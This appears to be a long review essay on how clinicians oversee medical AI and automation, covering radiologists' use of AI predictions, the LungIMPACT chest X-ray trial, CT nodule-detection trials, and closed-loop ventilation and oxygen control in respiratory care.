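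Underweighting the AI's prediction would, on its own, only reduce the AI's benefit, because the radiologist would still adjust her estimate in the right direction. The harm comes from treating the AI as an independent second opinion when both assessments are based on the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality, the radiologist sees a shadow and thinks it 60% likely, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is above the average patient's risk, it would raise her estimate if it were independent evidence. But the AI gave this lower probability after analysing the same shadow, so she should probably lower her estimate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, although correctly combining the two assessments would have lowered them.

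The table divides the radiologists' assessments into three groups by what the model predicts if a radiologist makes this mistake. The figures show how much further the radiologists' estimates were from the panel's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they could see the AI's prediction. A negative figure means their estimates became more accurate.

| If the radiologist treats the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change | Change with a correct combination |
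|---|---|---|---|
| She moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| She moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| She moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists got less than half the available benefit in the first group, and losses in the other two groups cancelled out that gain. The groupings depend on a statistical model of what the radiologists knew, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall finding of no improvement.

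These radiologists gave the AI less than a third of the weight they gave their own judgment, whereas the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment weighted the two almost equally. The scales differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but clinicians do not have one fixed tendency to trust or distrust software. They can also give AI a low average weight and still show automation bias. A radiologist who moves a little towards every prediction benefits too little from the accurate ones and still changes some correct answers because of the inaccurate ones.

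Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. In their calculation for cloudy areas in the lung, if missing a finding were harmful enough, radiologists would decide about half the cases, mostly without AI. The calculation assumes that radiologists keep using the predictions as badly as they did in the experiment. If they learned to combine the predictions properly with their own judgment, far more cases would go to radiologists with AI.

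Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data using 15 findings instead of two. Radiologists were 90.09% accurate without AI and 90.61% accurate with it, which amounts to about 5% fewer errors. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy improved slightly more with AI than equally accurate colleagues, while less accurate radiologists improved more than equally well-calibrated ones. The link between calibration and improvement was not statistically significant in two of the three parts of the experiment when Martin analysed them separately, so a hospital could not use it to choose who should have AI. On the two main findings, 48% of radiologists did better with AI.

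### Do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from many fields that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update that includes newer generative AI, found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people or AI alone.

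People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, on which the AI was equally accurate. The table adds a medical example from *RareLens* (2026), which tested an AI for rare diseases and counted a case as a success only if every step was right.

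| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Rare disease care | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it in the wrong places. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as in radiology. Showing an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average, which is consistent with the mixed results in medical experiments.

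Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely achieve all that their combined strengths would allow. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), doctors who diagnosed prostate cancer on MRI scans did better with AI than without it but worse than the AI alone, because they overruled it too often. They still did worse than the AI in a second round, even though the researchers had first shown them how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been.

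Many medical studies cannot show who is right. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that only 36 of 67 studies comparing clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI also reported how the AI did alone. A company can truthfully say that its product makes radiologists more accurate even if they disregard much of what it could contribute.

The better of the two is also a demanding benchmark. Researchers identify it after seeing the results, which favours whichever side was lucky in that experiment. A hospital choosing a tool does not have those results. These comparisons measure average performance on the tasks the researchers chose and leave out much of what a radiologist does, such as noticing that an X-ray belongs to the wrong patient.

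### A faster report without a faster diagnosis

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, the largest source of evidence on disagreements between radiologists and AI in a working service. Five English NHS trusts used qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai, on chest X-rays requested by GPs between July 2023 and December 2024. The trial tested whether moving suspicious X-rays up the queue would lead to earlier diagnosis of lung cancer.

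The trial randomised days rather than patients. On some days the software sent an alert for each X-ray it flagged as possibly abnormal so that staff could report it immediately, and on others it sent none. The software analysed every X-ray on both kinds of day, and the radiologist or reporting radiographer could see its marks when writing the report. The trial therefore tested the effect of the alerts and did not compare reading with AI to reading without it.

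The analysis included 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, of whom 558 were diagnosed with lung cancer. That is about six cancers per 1,000 X-rays, compared with 30 per 1,000 in the London audit used in the earlier worked example. The table shows median times from the X-ray.

| Time from X-ray to | Days without alerts | Days with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
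| CT scan, if within two weeks | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reporting was significantly faster, but no other difference, including in cancer stage at diagnosis, was statistically significant. The time to CT, 53 days, was longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans that doctors ordered later for unrelated reasons. The results are compatible with a wait for diagnosis from about 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the trial cannot exclude a modest effect in either direction.

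The most likely explanation is that reporting takes up little of the total wait. The alerts saved 13 hours out of about 46 days, or roughly 1%. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quotes Woznitza as saying "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". Of the 2,766 CT scans done within two weeks, only 477 met the NHS limit of 72 hours, and 172 were done on the same day as the X-ray.

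An earlier trial by some of the same researchers supports this explanation. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That trial included only 49 cancers, but it changed what happened to patients after the report, which LungIMPACT was designed not to do. Woznitza and colleagues recommend against using AI to prioritise the worklist in this setting. The result also weakens the case for judging the national rollout by reporting times, as the British government has done.

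### What reviewers found in the disagreements

The software and the signed report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total. The software looks for 29 types of abnormality, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and the researchers counted a disagreement over any of them. If both readings mentioned a suspicious mass but differed over the size of the heart, the X-ray still counted as a disagreement.

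Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers at each trust reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays. They left out 1,756 because they had already reviewed enough disagreements of the same common, less serious type. The table shows what they recommended and how many patients were later diagnosed with lung cancer.

| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays | Share of those reviewed | Later lung cancers |
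|---|---|---|---|
| CT for suspected lung cancer | 672 | 2.5% | 232 |
| CT for a nodule | 559 | 2.1% | 52 |
| Referral for another suspected cancer | 52 | 0.2% | 5 |
| Review by a chest specialist | 488 | 1.8% | 11 |
| Other hospital care | 146 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Action by the GP | 3,077 | 11.6% | 21 |
| No action | 21,511 | 81.2% | 57 |

According to the paper's abstract, expert review "identified actionable findings in 6,750 cases (23.9%)", but the six rows for actionable findings in this table add up to 4,994, or 18.8% of the X-rays reviewed. The difference is 1,756, exactly the number of X-rays that nobody reviewed. The abstract's figure appears to come from subtracting the 21,511 X-rays that needed no action from all 28,261 disagreements, which counts every unreviewed X-ray as actionable. The reviewers skipped these X-rays because they were unlikely to matter, so the true figure is probably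 close to 5,000.

Even 4,994 cannot be taken as the number of mistakes the software caught, because more than 60% of these X-rays needed only some action by the GP, which the report may already have recommended. The cancers in the table show how often this could happen. About 380 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray with some disagreement, but the software and the report disagreed about whether the X-ray was normal for only 75 of them. For the other 300 or so, both had called it abnormal but differed over the type of abnormality or something else on the image.

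Most disagreements between the software and the reviewers were over findings that the software reported and the reviewers judged absent. Across all types of abnormality, there were 28,133 of these, compared with 5,777 findings that the reviewers judged present and the software missed. For nodules, the reviewers accepted 1,306 of the software's findings on these X-rays and rejected 5,783. These counts don't measure the software's general accuracy, because they leave out the 70% of X-rays on which it agreed with the report.

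The reviewers were not always right. Of the rejected nodule findings, 150 (2.6%) were in patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, about four times the average rate in the trial. In some of these cases, the software had probably marked the tumour as something else, such as an opacity, and the reviewers had accepted that label. In others, the reviewers may have dismissed a real tumour.

Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, found a similar imbalance at a German university hospital with another company's software. The radiologists had written their reports without AI. The software differed from those reports on at least one of four conditions in 42.9% of 1,506 patients, and two chest specialists who could see its output settled the disagreements. The software reported nodules in 173 patients whom the specialists judged to have none, and missed eight that they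 judged real.

Many of the software's mistakes would be obvious to a person, such as mistaking nipples, catheters and blood vessels seen end-on for nodules. Radiologists sometimes overlooked small nodules that the software found, but they were much better at detecting fluid around the lungs, which they diagnosed in 20.6% of patients compared with the software's 11.5%. Small amounts of fluid show best from the side, and the software analysed only the front view. A radiologist has good reason to overrule the AI on the basis of an image it never received.

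### The 75 cancers on which they disagreed

Expert reviewers can miss the same things as the colleagues they are checking. Later cancer diagnoses are a more independent test, and Woznitza and colleagues compared the software with the X-ray report for all 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer. The final column of the table compares each group's average time to diagnosis with that of patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both the software and the report, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

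| Called abnormal by | Cancers | Median days to diagnosis | Relative time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 38 | 1 |
| AI only | 53 | 106 | 2.27 (1.75–2.96) |
| Report only | 22 | 50 | 1.24 (0.83–1.84) |
| Neither | 33 | 177 | 3.43 (2.47–4.75) |

When the two disagreed, the AI had called the X-ray abnormal in 53 of 75 cases, or 71%. Everyone in this table had cancer, so "abnormal" was always the right call and the comparison leaves out false alarms. A program that called every X-ray abnormal would be right in every disagreement, so these figures don't show that the AI is right more than twice as often as the radiologist overall.

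"Abnormal" also covered any abnormality, not only the tumour. If the software flagged an enlarged heart but missed the tumour, the patient still counts among the 53. The same applies to the 22 patients whose X-rays were abnormal only according to the report.

The waiting times are good evidence that the radiologist's report largely determined what happened next, as the rules intend. When the radiologist reported the X-ray as abnormal, the patient was diagnosed fairly quickly whether or not the software also flagged it, and the difference between the two waits, 38 and 50 days, could be due to chance. When only the software flagged the X-ray, the median wait was 106 days. A correct flag from the software was of little use to the patient once the radiologist had dismissed it.

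Following the AI would not necessarily have saved these 53 patients two months. Tumours that a radiologist dismisses are likely to be fainter than those that both the radiologist and the AI detect, and a CT might not have led to an immediate diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error, though they had not finished analysing the cases. Arjun Nair, a radiologist on the trial, told UCLH that the team needs to find out whether these patients have something in common. If they do, hospitals could review only that group.

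Without such a pattern, the workload would be hard to justify. A hospital that rechecked every disagreement would review more than 500 X-rays for each of the 53 patients. It could shorten the list by checking only X-rays reported as normal on which the software marked a nodule or an opacity, perhaps in patients already at higher risk, but the trial did not test this.

The 53 cases may also include several kinds of mistake. The reporters could see the software's marks, so some probably looked at a mark on a tumour and rejected it, which is under-reliance. Others may not have opened the AI's output, or stopped paying attention to it after many false alarms. Woznitza and colleagues mention this last risk, although the reporters said they could dismiss most false marks quickly.

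Automation bias is harder to detect in this table because it turns disagreement into agreement. If a radiologist would have noticed a tumour without AI but relaxed because the software had marked nothing, the patient is among the 33 whose X-rays neither the radiologist nor the AI called abnormal. Reporters called 89% of the AI-flagged cancers abnormal but only 40% of the unflagged ones (22 of 55). The unflagged cancers were probably harder to see. Nobody in the trial read without AI, so the trial cannot show whether automation bias widened the gap.

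### More nodules on CT, and no cancers

Even when a radiologist and the software both detect a nodule on CT, acting on it may be wrong. In a trial at Seoul National University Hospital, Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues randomly assigned 911 people without symptoms to have their scans read with or without AI that helps find nodules, according to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*. All the participants had chosen to have a health check between May and September 2025. Ten chest radiologists read the scans. A scan counted as positive if it showed a nodule in category 3 or 4 of Lung-RADS, the American scale for nodules found in screening.

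| Result | Without AI (464 people) | With AI (447 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any nodule | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| Positive scan | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Advised to have a follow-up CT | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Lung cancer diagnosed within about seven months | 0 | 0 |
| Average reading time | 172 seconds | 187 seconds |

With the AI, the number of people advised to have another scan roughly doubled, from about 34 to 68, and positive scans increased by nearly two-thirds. Both differences were narrowly statistically significant. Reading times did not differ significantly, so the AI created more work for the hospital later without saving the radiologists any.

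Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during a median follow-up of about 215 days. The follow-up was too short to call the extra findings useless, since a cancer whose volume doubles in 400 days would have grown little by then. There might also be only a handful of cancers in a low-risk group of this size. But there is no evidence yet that the extra scans helped anyone, and they are the increase in follow-up that NICE feared for patients with symptoms.

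These results are not clear evidence of automation bias, because the radiologists could see the nodules themselves and many were probably real. The AI drew their attention to spots they would otherwise have passed over, and once they had seen a spot of a certain size, guidelines determined what they should recommend. Radiologists can confirm that the software has found a nodule more easily than they can justify ignoring it.

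An earlier trial at the same hospital had a better result with chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* reports that AI helped radiologists find more nodules that needed action in 11,062 health-check X-rays, without increasing false referrals. X-rays show fewer tiny nodules than CT does, which may explain part of the difference.

Records from two Beijing hospitals suggest that AI's effect on radiologists' accuracy varies by hospital. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) compared junior radiologists' draft reports with the versions their senior colleagues had corrected, before and after each hospital introduced AI.

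| Junior radiologists' reports | Anzhen before | Anzhen after | Changgung before | Changgung after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed nodules | 8.4% | 5.16% | 10.98% | 11.28% |
| False positives | 2.36% | 9.77% | 2.96% | 3.74% |
| Accuracy | 95.27% | 92.77% | 93.33% | 92.23% |

At Anzhen Hospital, the juniors missed fewer nodules with AI but reported many more that their seniors then deleted. At Changgung Hospital, they missed about as many as before. Accuracy fell slightly at both hospitals. The paper's abstract assigns the accuracy figures to the wrong hospitals. The patients differed between the two periods, and the seniors could also see the AI's output. If the seniors began to accept small nodules because the AI had marked them, a junior who sensibly left one out would now be counted as having missed it.

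### Half a million X-rays without a comparison group

A much larger study, which found the 209 previously undiagnosed cancers mentioned earlier, had no comparison group without AI. Cipriano reports that between January 2025 and August 2026, 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania ran the software on 494,688 X-rays taken for any reason. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel re-examined those the software had flagged. The reviewers selected 4,288 for further tests, about 20 for every cancer found.

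That is a manageable number of tests, and probably far fewer than the software's unfiltered flags would have produced. But the hospitals' own radiologists would have noticed some of the 209 cancers without AI, and the study cannot show how many. The panel also gave the flagged X-rays an additional human reading, which may account for some of the benefit. It might have found cancers on unflagged X-rays too if it had reviewed them.

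Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Prague company that develops AI for medical imaging. He suggested that the approach can find patients earlier, because 44.1% of the newly diagnosed patients had cancer at stages I to III, before it had spread to distant parts of the body. Among patients whose cancer was already known or treated, 29.3% were at those stages. People with known cancer have had more time for it to spread, so this difference would be expected even if the software had no effect. A fair test would compare new diagnoses at hospitals using the software with new diagnoses at similar hospitals without it.

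In the study, 45.5% of the patients with new cancers whose age could be assessed were younger than 55 or older than 75, so the Czech screening programme would not have invited them for a CT scan. If the software flags a tumour on an X-ray taken for a broken rib, the radiologist reading it may be the only person able to act on the finding.

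## How does oversight work in respiratory therapy?

Respiratory therapists, and the nurses, doctors and physiologists who share their work, oversee automation in two ways. Some software only gives advice, such as a diagnosis from a breathing test or a prompt to reduce ventilator support, and nothing happens until a clinician acts on it. In closed-loop ventilation, the machine adjusts the treatment automatically, while the clinician sets targets, watches the patient and steps in when something goes wrong.

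There is almost no direct evidence on automation bias among respiratory therapists, and the closest experiment tested lung specialists. Studies have measured how well the software performs and what staff think of it, but none of those described here gave therapists wrong advice from the software and counted how often they followed it.

### Breathing care for people with lung cancer

A badly performed breathing test can make the lungs look weaker than they are. If nobody notices, a patient with lung cancer may not get surgery as a result. Patients may need extra oxygen or a ventilator after surgery, or when a tumour, infection or treatment causes respiratory failure.

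As the patient recovers, staff gradually reduce the ventilator's support (weaning) and decide when to take out the breathing tube (extubation). Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* that more time on a ventilator raises the risk of pneumonia. But if staff remove the tube too soon, they often have to put it back, and those patients are more likely to die.

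Most of the evidence on automation comes from patients with conditions other than lung cancer. Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022) set out the plan for ACTiVE, a large trial of closed-loop ventilation, in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*. They excluded anyone who had recently had a lung or lobe removed, both standard operations for lung cancer.

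Alqahtani and colleagues describe the nearest surgical evidence, a trial in patients recovering from heart surgery. Patients on the automated mode INTELLiVENT-ASV spent 30% more time at the best settings than those on conventional ventilation, and their risk of severely low oxygen was about a quarter as high. Heart surgery leaves the lungs whole, so the same settings may not suit a patient who has just had a lobe of a lung removed.

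### Advice on breathing tests

*Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Spirometry in Primary Healthcare* (Alobaidi, 2026) describes an early comparison in which a model trained on patient data diagnosed 82% of cases correctly, while 120 lung specialists averaged 44.6%. *Collaboration between explainable artificial intelligence and pulmonologists* (Das, Happaerts and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test of specialists using such a model.

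The researchers asked 16 specialists at a Belgian hospital, and later 62 from across Europe, to diagnose 24 patients from their breathing tests. The specialists gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestions with a chart of the measurements for and against each one, and could then revise their answer. They were deliberately given extra cases the AI got wrong, so its first suggestion was wrong for nine of the 24 patients.

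| Correct first diagnosis | AI alone | Specialists alone | Specialists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 specialists, one hospital | 62.5% | 65.1% | 75.5% |
| 62 specialists, across Europe | 62.5% | 69.3% | 74.6% |

The specialists did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found in other fields, where people working with AI tend to outperform both when the people are more accurate than the AI, although here the specialists were only slightly more accurate. Part of the gain may also have come from looking at each report twice, which can't be ruled out because no group reread the reports without AI.

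When the AI's first suggestion was wrong, the specialists' accuracy fell slightly but significantly. Das and colleagues conclude that the risk of automation bias was limited, partly because the specialists agreed more with correct suggestions than with wrong ones. But the study's design made wrong advice easy to resist, because the specialists had already committed to an answer and the AI displayed a second suggestion whenever another disease scored above 15%. In the larger group's cases, the second suggestion was correct for six of the nine patients whose first suggestion was wrong, so the advice left out the right answer for only three of the 24 patients. Two of the researchers co-founded ArtiQ, which sells the software.

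General practice is a harder setting because clinicians there interpret fewer breathing tests. Alobaidi describes the SPIRO-AID trial, which randomly assigned 234 primary care clinicians to interpret 50 patients' results with or without AI. The AI was ArtiQ.Spiro, which NICE has allowed the NHS to use while its maker collects evidence. Clinicians with AI chose the correct diagnosis 9.0 percentage points more often overall (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 13.3) and 15.9 points more often for COPD. Only 133 of the 234 finished all 50 cases, so those who stayed may have been unusually motivated. The average gain doesn't measure how often clinicians adopted a wrong diagnosis from the software.

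Clinics may turn to AI when they lack experts. In *Spirometry services in England post-pandemic and the potential role of AI*, an interview study, one consultant welcomed AI because of a "massive workforce shortage". If nobody at a clinic is confident with breathing tests, the person who signs the diagnosis will find it hard to notice a wrong one.

Software can also grade how well the patient performed the test, a task closer to the therapist's own skill. Alobaidi reports that after general practitioners began using one such model, their monthly share of good-quality tests rose by about 21% on one standard measure and 36% on another. But automated graders can disagree widely. A newer algorithm accepted 69.2% of 21,795 test sessions from a Canadian study, whereas the original spirometer software had accepted 94.7%. A therapist who relies on a "pass" from one program may send the surgeon a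 result that another would have rejected.

### Prompts to reduce ventilator support

A different problem with weaning advice is that staff often don't act on it. In *Interaction of Critical Care Practitioners With a Decision Support Tool*, Hartmann, Farris and colleagues (2020) used rules from a published ventilation protocol to generate recommendations for ten children with respiratory failure. Respiratory therapists completed 99 short surveys about the advice, and doctors and nurse practitioners completed 96.

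| Recommendations that staff considered | Respiratory therapists | Doctors and nurse practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| Possible to carry out | 29.9% | 26.3% |

The two groups rarely disagreed. Most preferred to leave the ventilator as it was, even as the children improved, and many worried about unsettling a stable patient or giving breaths that were too small. The study did not establish which recommendations were right, so this could be under-reliance on the tool or, equally, good judgement about advice that was too aggressive. With only ten patients, a few difficult cases could also account for much of the result.

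Staff can also fail to follow a protocol they agree with. Yildirim and colleagues spent 47 hours observing three American intensive care units, one attached to a cancer centre, and interviewed nurses and therapists. They were studying a daily routine called "Wake Up and Breathe", which did not involve AI. A nurse stops the patient's sedation, and shortly afterwards a therapist withdraws the ventilator's support to see if the patient can breathe alone.

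The researchers never saw staff carry out the routine as written, more because of uncertainty and staffing than disagreement with it. Nurses were unsure which patients were eligible, which drugs counted as sedatives and when the therapist would arrive. One or two therapists covered all 16 to 20 patients in a unit. Some therapists started the breathing test while the patient was still sedated, because waiting for the nurse would have delayed everyone else. When unsure, staff turned to tasks they knew they had to do, and the chance to wean the patient that day often passed.

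A software prompt might not help. The units' electronic records already prompted staff for both steps, but nurses said the sedation prompt was hard to find. Therapists also depend on nurses to tell them, for instance, whether a fast heart rate is normal for a particular patient. Without that information, a therapist cannot properly check an AI's advice to start weaning, even if she exercises independent judgement.

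The records could mislead anyone studying oversight. When staff postponed a breathing test, they sometimes recorded a medical reason for not doing it, and the system ignored a test done later that day. A hospital that counted these entries would mistake delays for clinical decisions to overrule the protocol. An AI trained on them could wrongly learn that patients were unfit for weaning when the test was delayed because their therapist was busy.

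### One cycle of closed-loop ventilation

The table follows one cycle of INTELLiVENT-ASV, the mode tested in ACTiVE.

| Step | What the machine does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Reads blood oxygen through the skin, carbon dioxide in exhaled air, and breathing effort | Attach the sensors and compare them with blood samples |
| Target | Compares the readings with target zones | Enter sex and height, choose the patient's condition and adjust the zones |
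| Adjustment | Changes the size and rate of breaths, the pressure and the oxygen | Nothing, unless they disagree |
| Limits | Keeps each setting within a permitted range | Set the range |
| Alarm | Alerts staff when a reading crosses an alarm limit | Find the cause |
| Takeover | Continues until staff intervene or a fault stops it | Change the settings or the mode |

The ventilator's software uses carbon dioxide readings mainly to control how much air the patient gets per minute. It calculates the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work. It uses oxygen readings to control the oxygen supply and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. In *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial plan for heart surgery patients, the ventilator could vary this pressure between 5 and 12 centimetres of water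 and the oxygen between 30% and 100%.

The ventilator can also start weaning. It can lower its support, run a 30-minute breathing test and restore the earlier settings if the patient struggles, according to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial. A clinician still decides when to remove the tube.

Staff make the most important decisions before the ventilator makes its first adjustment. For most patients, the target for exhaled carbon dioxide is 35 to 45 millimetres of mercury. For patients who live with high carbon dioxide, as some people with severe COPD do, it is 45 to 55. COPD is common in people with lung cancer because smoking causes both. If staff leave a patient who lives with high carbon dioxide on the normal setting, the ventilator will steadily adjust towards the wrong target, even though every reading on the screen may look satisfactory.

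The sensor can be misleading too. If the exhaled reading is 42, inside the normal zone, but a blood sample shows 50, the ventilator will not give more air because it only has the exhaled reading. Under the heart surgery plan, staff should shift the target when the two readings differ by 5 or more.

Automatic correction can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose mucus partly blocks an airway and blood oxygen falls from 94% to 90%. The ventilator raises the oxygen concentration it delivers from 40% to 60%, and the reading returns to 94%. A nurse who looks only at that reading will see no change, although the patient now needs more oxygen to maintain it. If staff adjusted the oxygen manually, someone would have had to turn it up and would probably have asked why. To notice the decline when the adjustment is automatic, staff need to monitor the oxygen setting as well as the patient's blood oxygen.

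The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists automation bias among the hazards of such devices. In an earlier draft, the agency warned that staff who interact less with a device may not understand the patient's condition well enough to intervene, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA Law Blog's *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* reports that the draft also recommended training in which users experience complacency and automation failure firsthand. In Skitka's flight experiments, explaining the errors in advance reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which are the greater worry when a ventilator gives no alarm.

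### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports on ACTiVE, a trial in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The researchers randomly assigned adults to INTELLiVENT-ASV or conventional ventilation within an hour of starting on a ventilator. They analysed 1,201 of the 1,514 patients and excluded the others for lack of written consent, almost equally from both groups.

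The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died counted as having zero.

| Outcome | Closed-loop (602 patients) | Conventional (599 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Time on the ventilator among survivors | 3.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
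| Severely low oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, such as turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Ventilation quality was significantly better with automation, meaning the settings were more often in a range thought to protect the lungs. However, The Bottom Line notes that the researchers had enough data to measure this in only 13% of patients. The researchers also judged quality by measurements that the software is designed to control, so automation could be expected to do well.

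The Bottom Line concludes that the trial "establishes safety" for automated modes, which is too strong. The results are compatible with a risk of death from 14% lower to 25% higher, and with survivors spending up to 1.4 more days on the ventilator. A fairer conclusion is that automation produced results similar to those of careful manual care, with no clear sign of harm.

ACTiVE reveals less about oversight. Doctors and nurses could change the settings whenever they were worried, and patients in the automated group spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in the assigned mode, so staff rarely switched the automation off for long. The automation may have seldom needed correcting, or staff may have stopped checking it closely. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often the machine made a poor adjustment and how often somebody noticed, which a comparison of average outcomes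 doesn't show.

The trial also compared automation with unusually good manual care. Staff in the conventional group followed a protocol and checked at least three times a day whether patients could do more of their own breathing. NEJM Clinician describes a meta-analysis of 62 smaller trials, many of them in units with more variable practice, which found that automated weaning shortened ventilation in adults by an average of 1.7 days. Automation may help most where staff often miss the chance to wean a patient, as they did in the units Yildirim and colleagues observed. Even there, a nurse would have to stop the sedation and a doctor would have to agree to remove the tube.

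Hospitals may hope to save staff time with these ventilators. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, a systematic review, found that several automated modes needed fewer manual adjustments, but it found too little research to judge the effect on overall workload. The studies it reviewed seldom reported on safety. ACTiVE did not test lower staffing, so it does not show that a hospital could safely use automation to give each nurse or therapist more patients.

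### When the sensor is wrong

The SAVE-O2 AI trial, published in August 2026, compared automated oxygen adjustment with adjustment by nurses and respiratory therapists. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care research, the trial analysed 300 patients at four American hospitals, none of whom were on a ventilator. In one group, a device called the O2matic PRO100 adjusted the oxygen continuously. In the other, staff adjusted it by hand, typically checking every one to two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards.

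Patients on the device had blood oxygen in the target range 85% of the time, compared with 63% for those under manual control. Most of the improvement came from avoiding too much oxygen, but time with low oxygen also fell, from 3.6% to 2.0%. The trial found no clear difference in deaths, respiratory failure or time in hospital, but it was too small to rule one out.

Each patient wore two oxygen sensors, one connected to the device and the other to the hospital's monitors. Automation increased the time in range by 28 percentage points when measured by the device's sensor, but by 14 points when measured by the hospital's. Part of the apparent benefit therefore came from judging the device by its own readings.

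One case shows why the second sensor matters. While a patient slept, the device received a poor signal and raised the oxygen to 15 litres a minute, its maximum. The patient then had a nosebleed. The device's alarm sounded only in the patient's room, so the hospital sensor was also needed to alert staff elsewhere on the ward. Critical Care Reviews notes that the researchers did not report how often clinicians overrode the device, which would have been among the most useful evidence on oversight.

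### Fixed rules and learned models

Despite the trial's name, the O2matic appears to use feedback control rather than a model trained on data. The table shows how the main systems in this section work.

| System | How it produces its output | Who changes the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weaning tool for children | Fixed rules from a protocol | Staff |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV | Fixed equations and feedback control | The machine |
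| O2matic PRO100 | Feedback from the trend in oxygen readings | The machine |
| Breathing-test diagnosis | Model trained on patient data | Staff |
| Breathing-test grading | Model trained on test recordings | Staff, who repeat a poor test |

In these examples, the machines that act alone follow fixed rules, while the learned models only advise. Fixed rules make a machine's behaviour easier to predict, so staff can learn when it is likely to go wrong, but the rules do not protect against a bad sensor or the wrong target. The FDA's closed-loop guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks companies that use it to discuss their plans with the agency.

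Therapists may also consult AI that answers written questions. Peng, Asghar and Szabo found in *AI in home mechanical ventilation* that OpenEvidence, a service popular with American doctors, could still cite an overnight oxygen test as a condition for insurance cover of home breathing support in COPD. The US government had dropped that requirement in 2025. Such tools also mixed sources on children and adults when asked about ventilator settings. A clinician who followed the outdated answer would order a needless test, a commission error she could have avoided by checking the current rule.

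### What can carry over from radiology

Therapists' stated views on AI may not reliably predict how they use it, as Gaube and colleagues found with radiologists. Sreedharan, Alharbi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 448 people in the profession in Saudi Arabia for *Artificial intelligence in respiratory care*. Only 8.5% said that they worked with AI, and 16% did not know what it meant. About 30% agreed that AI had no limitations in their work, which would be alarming if they took the statement literally. However, only about half the respondents worked in hospitals, and most had five years' experience or less.

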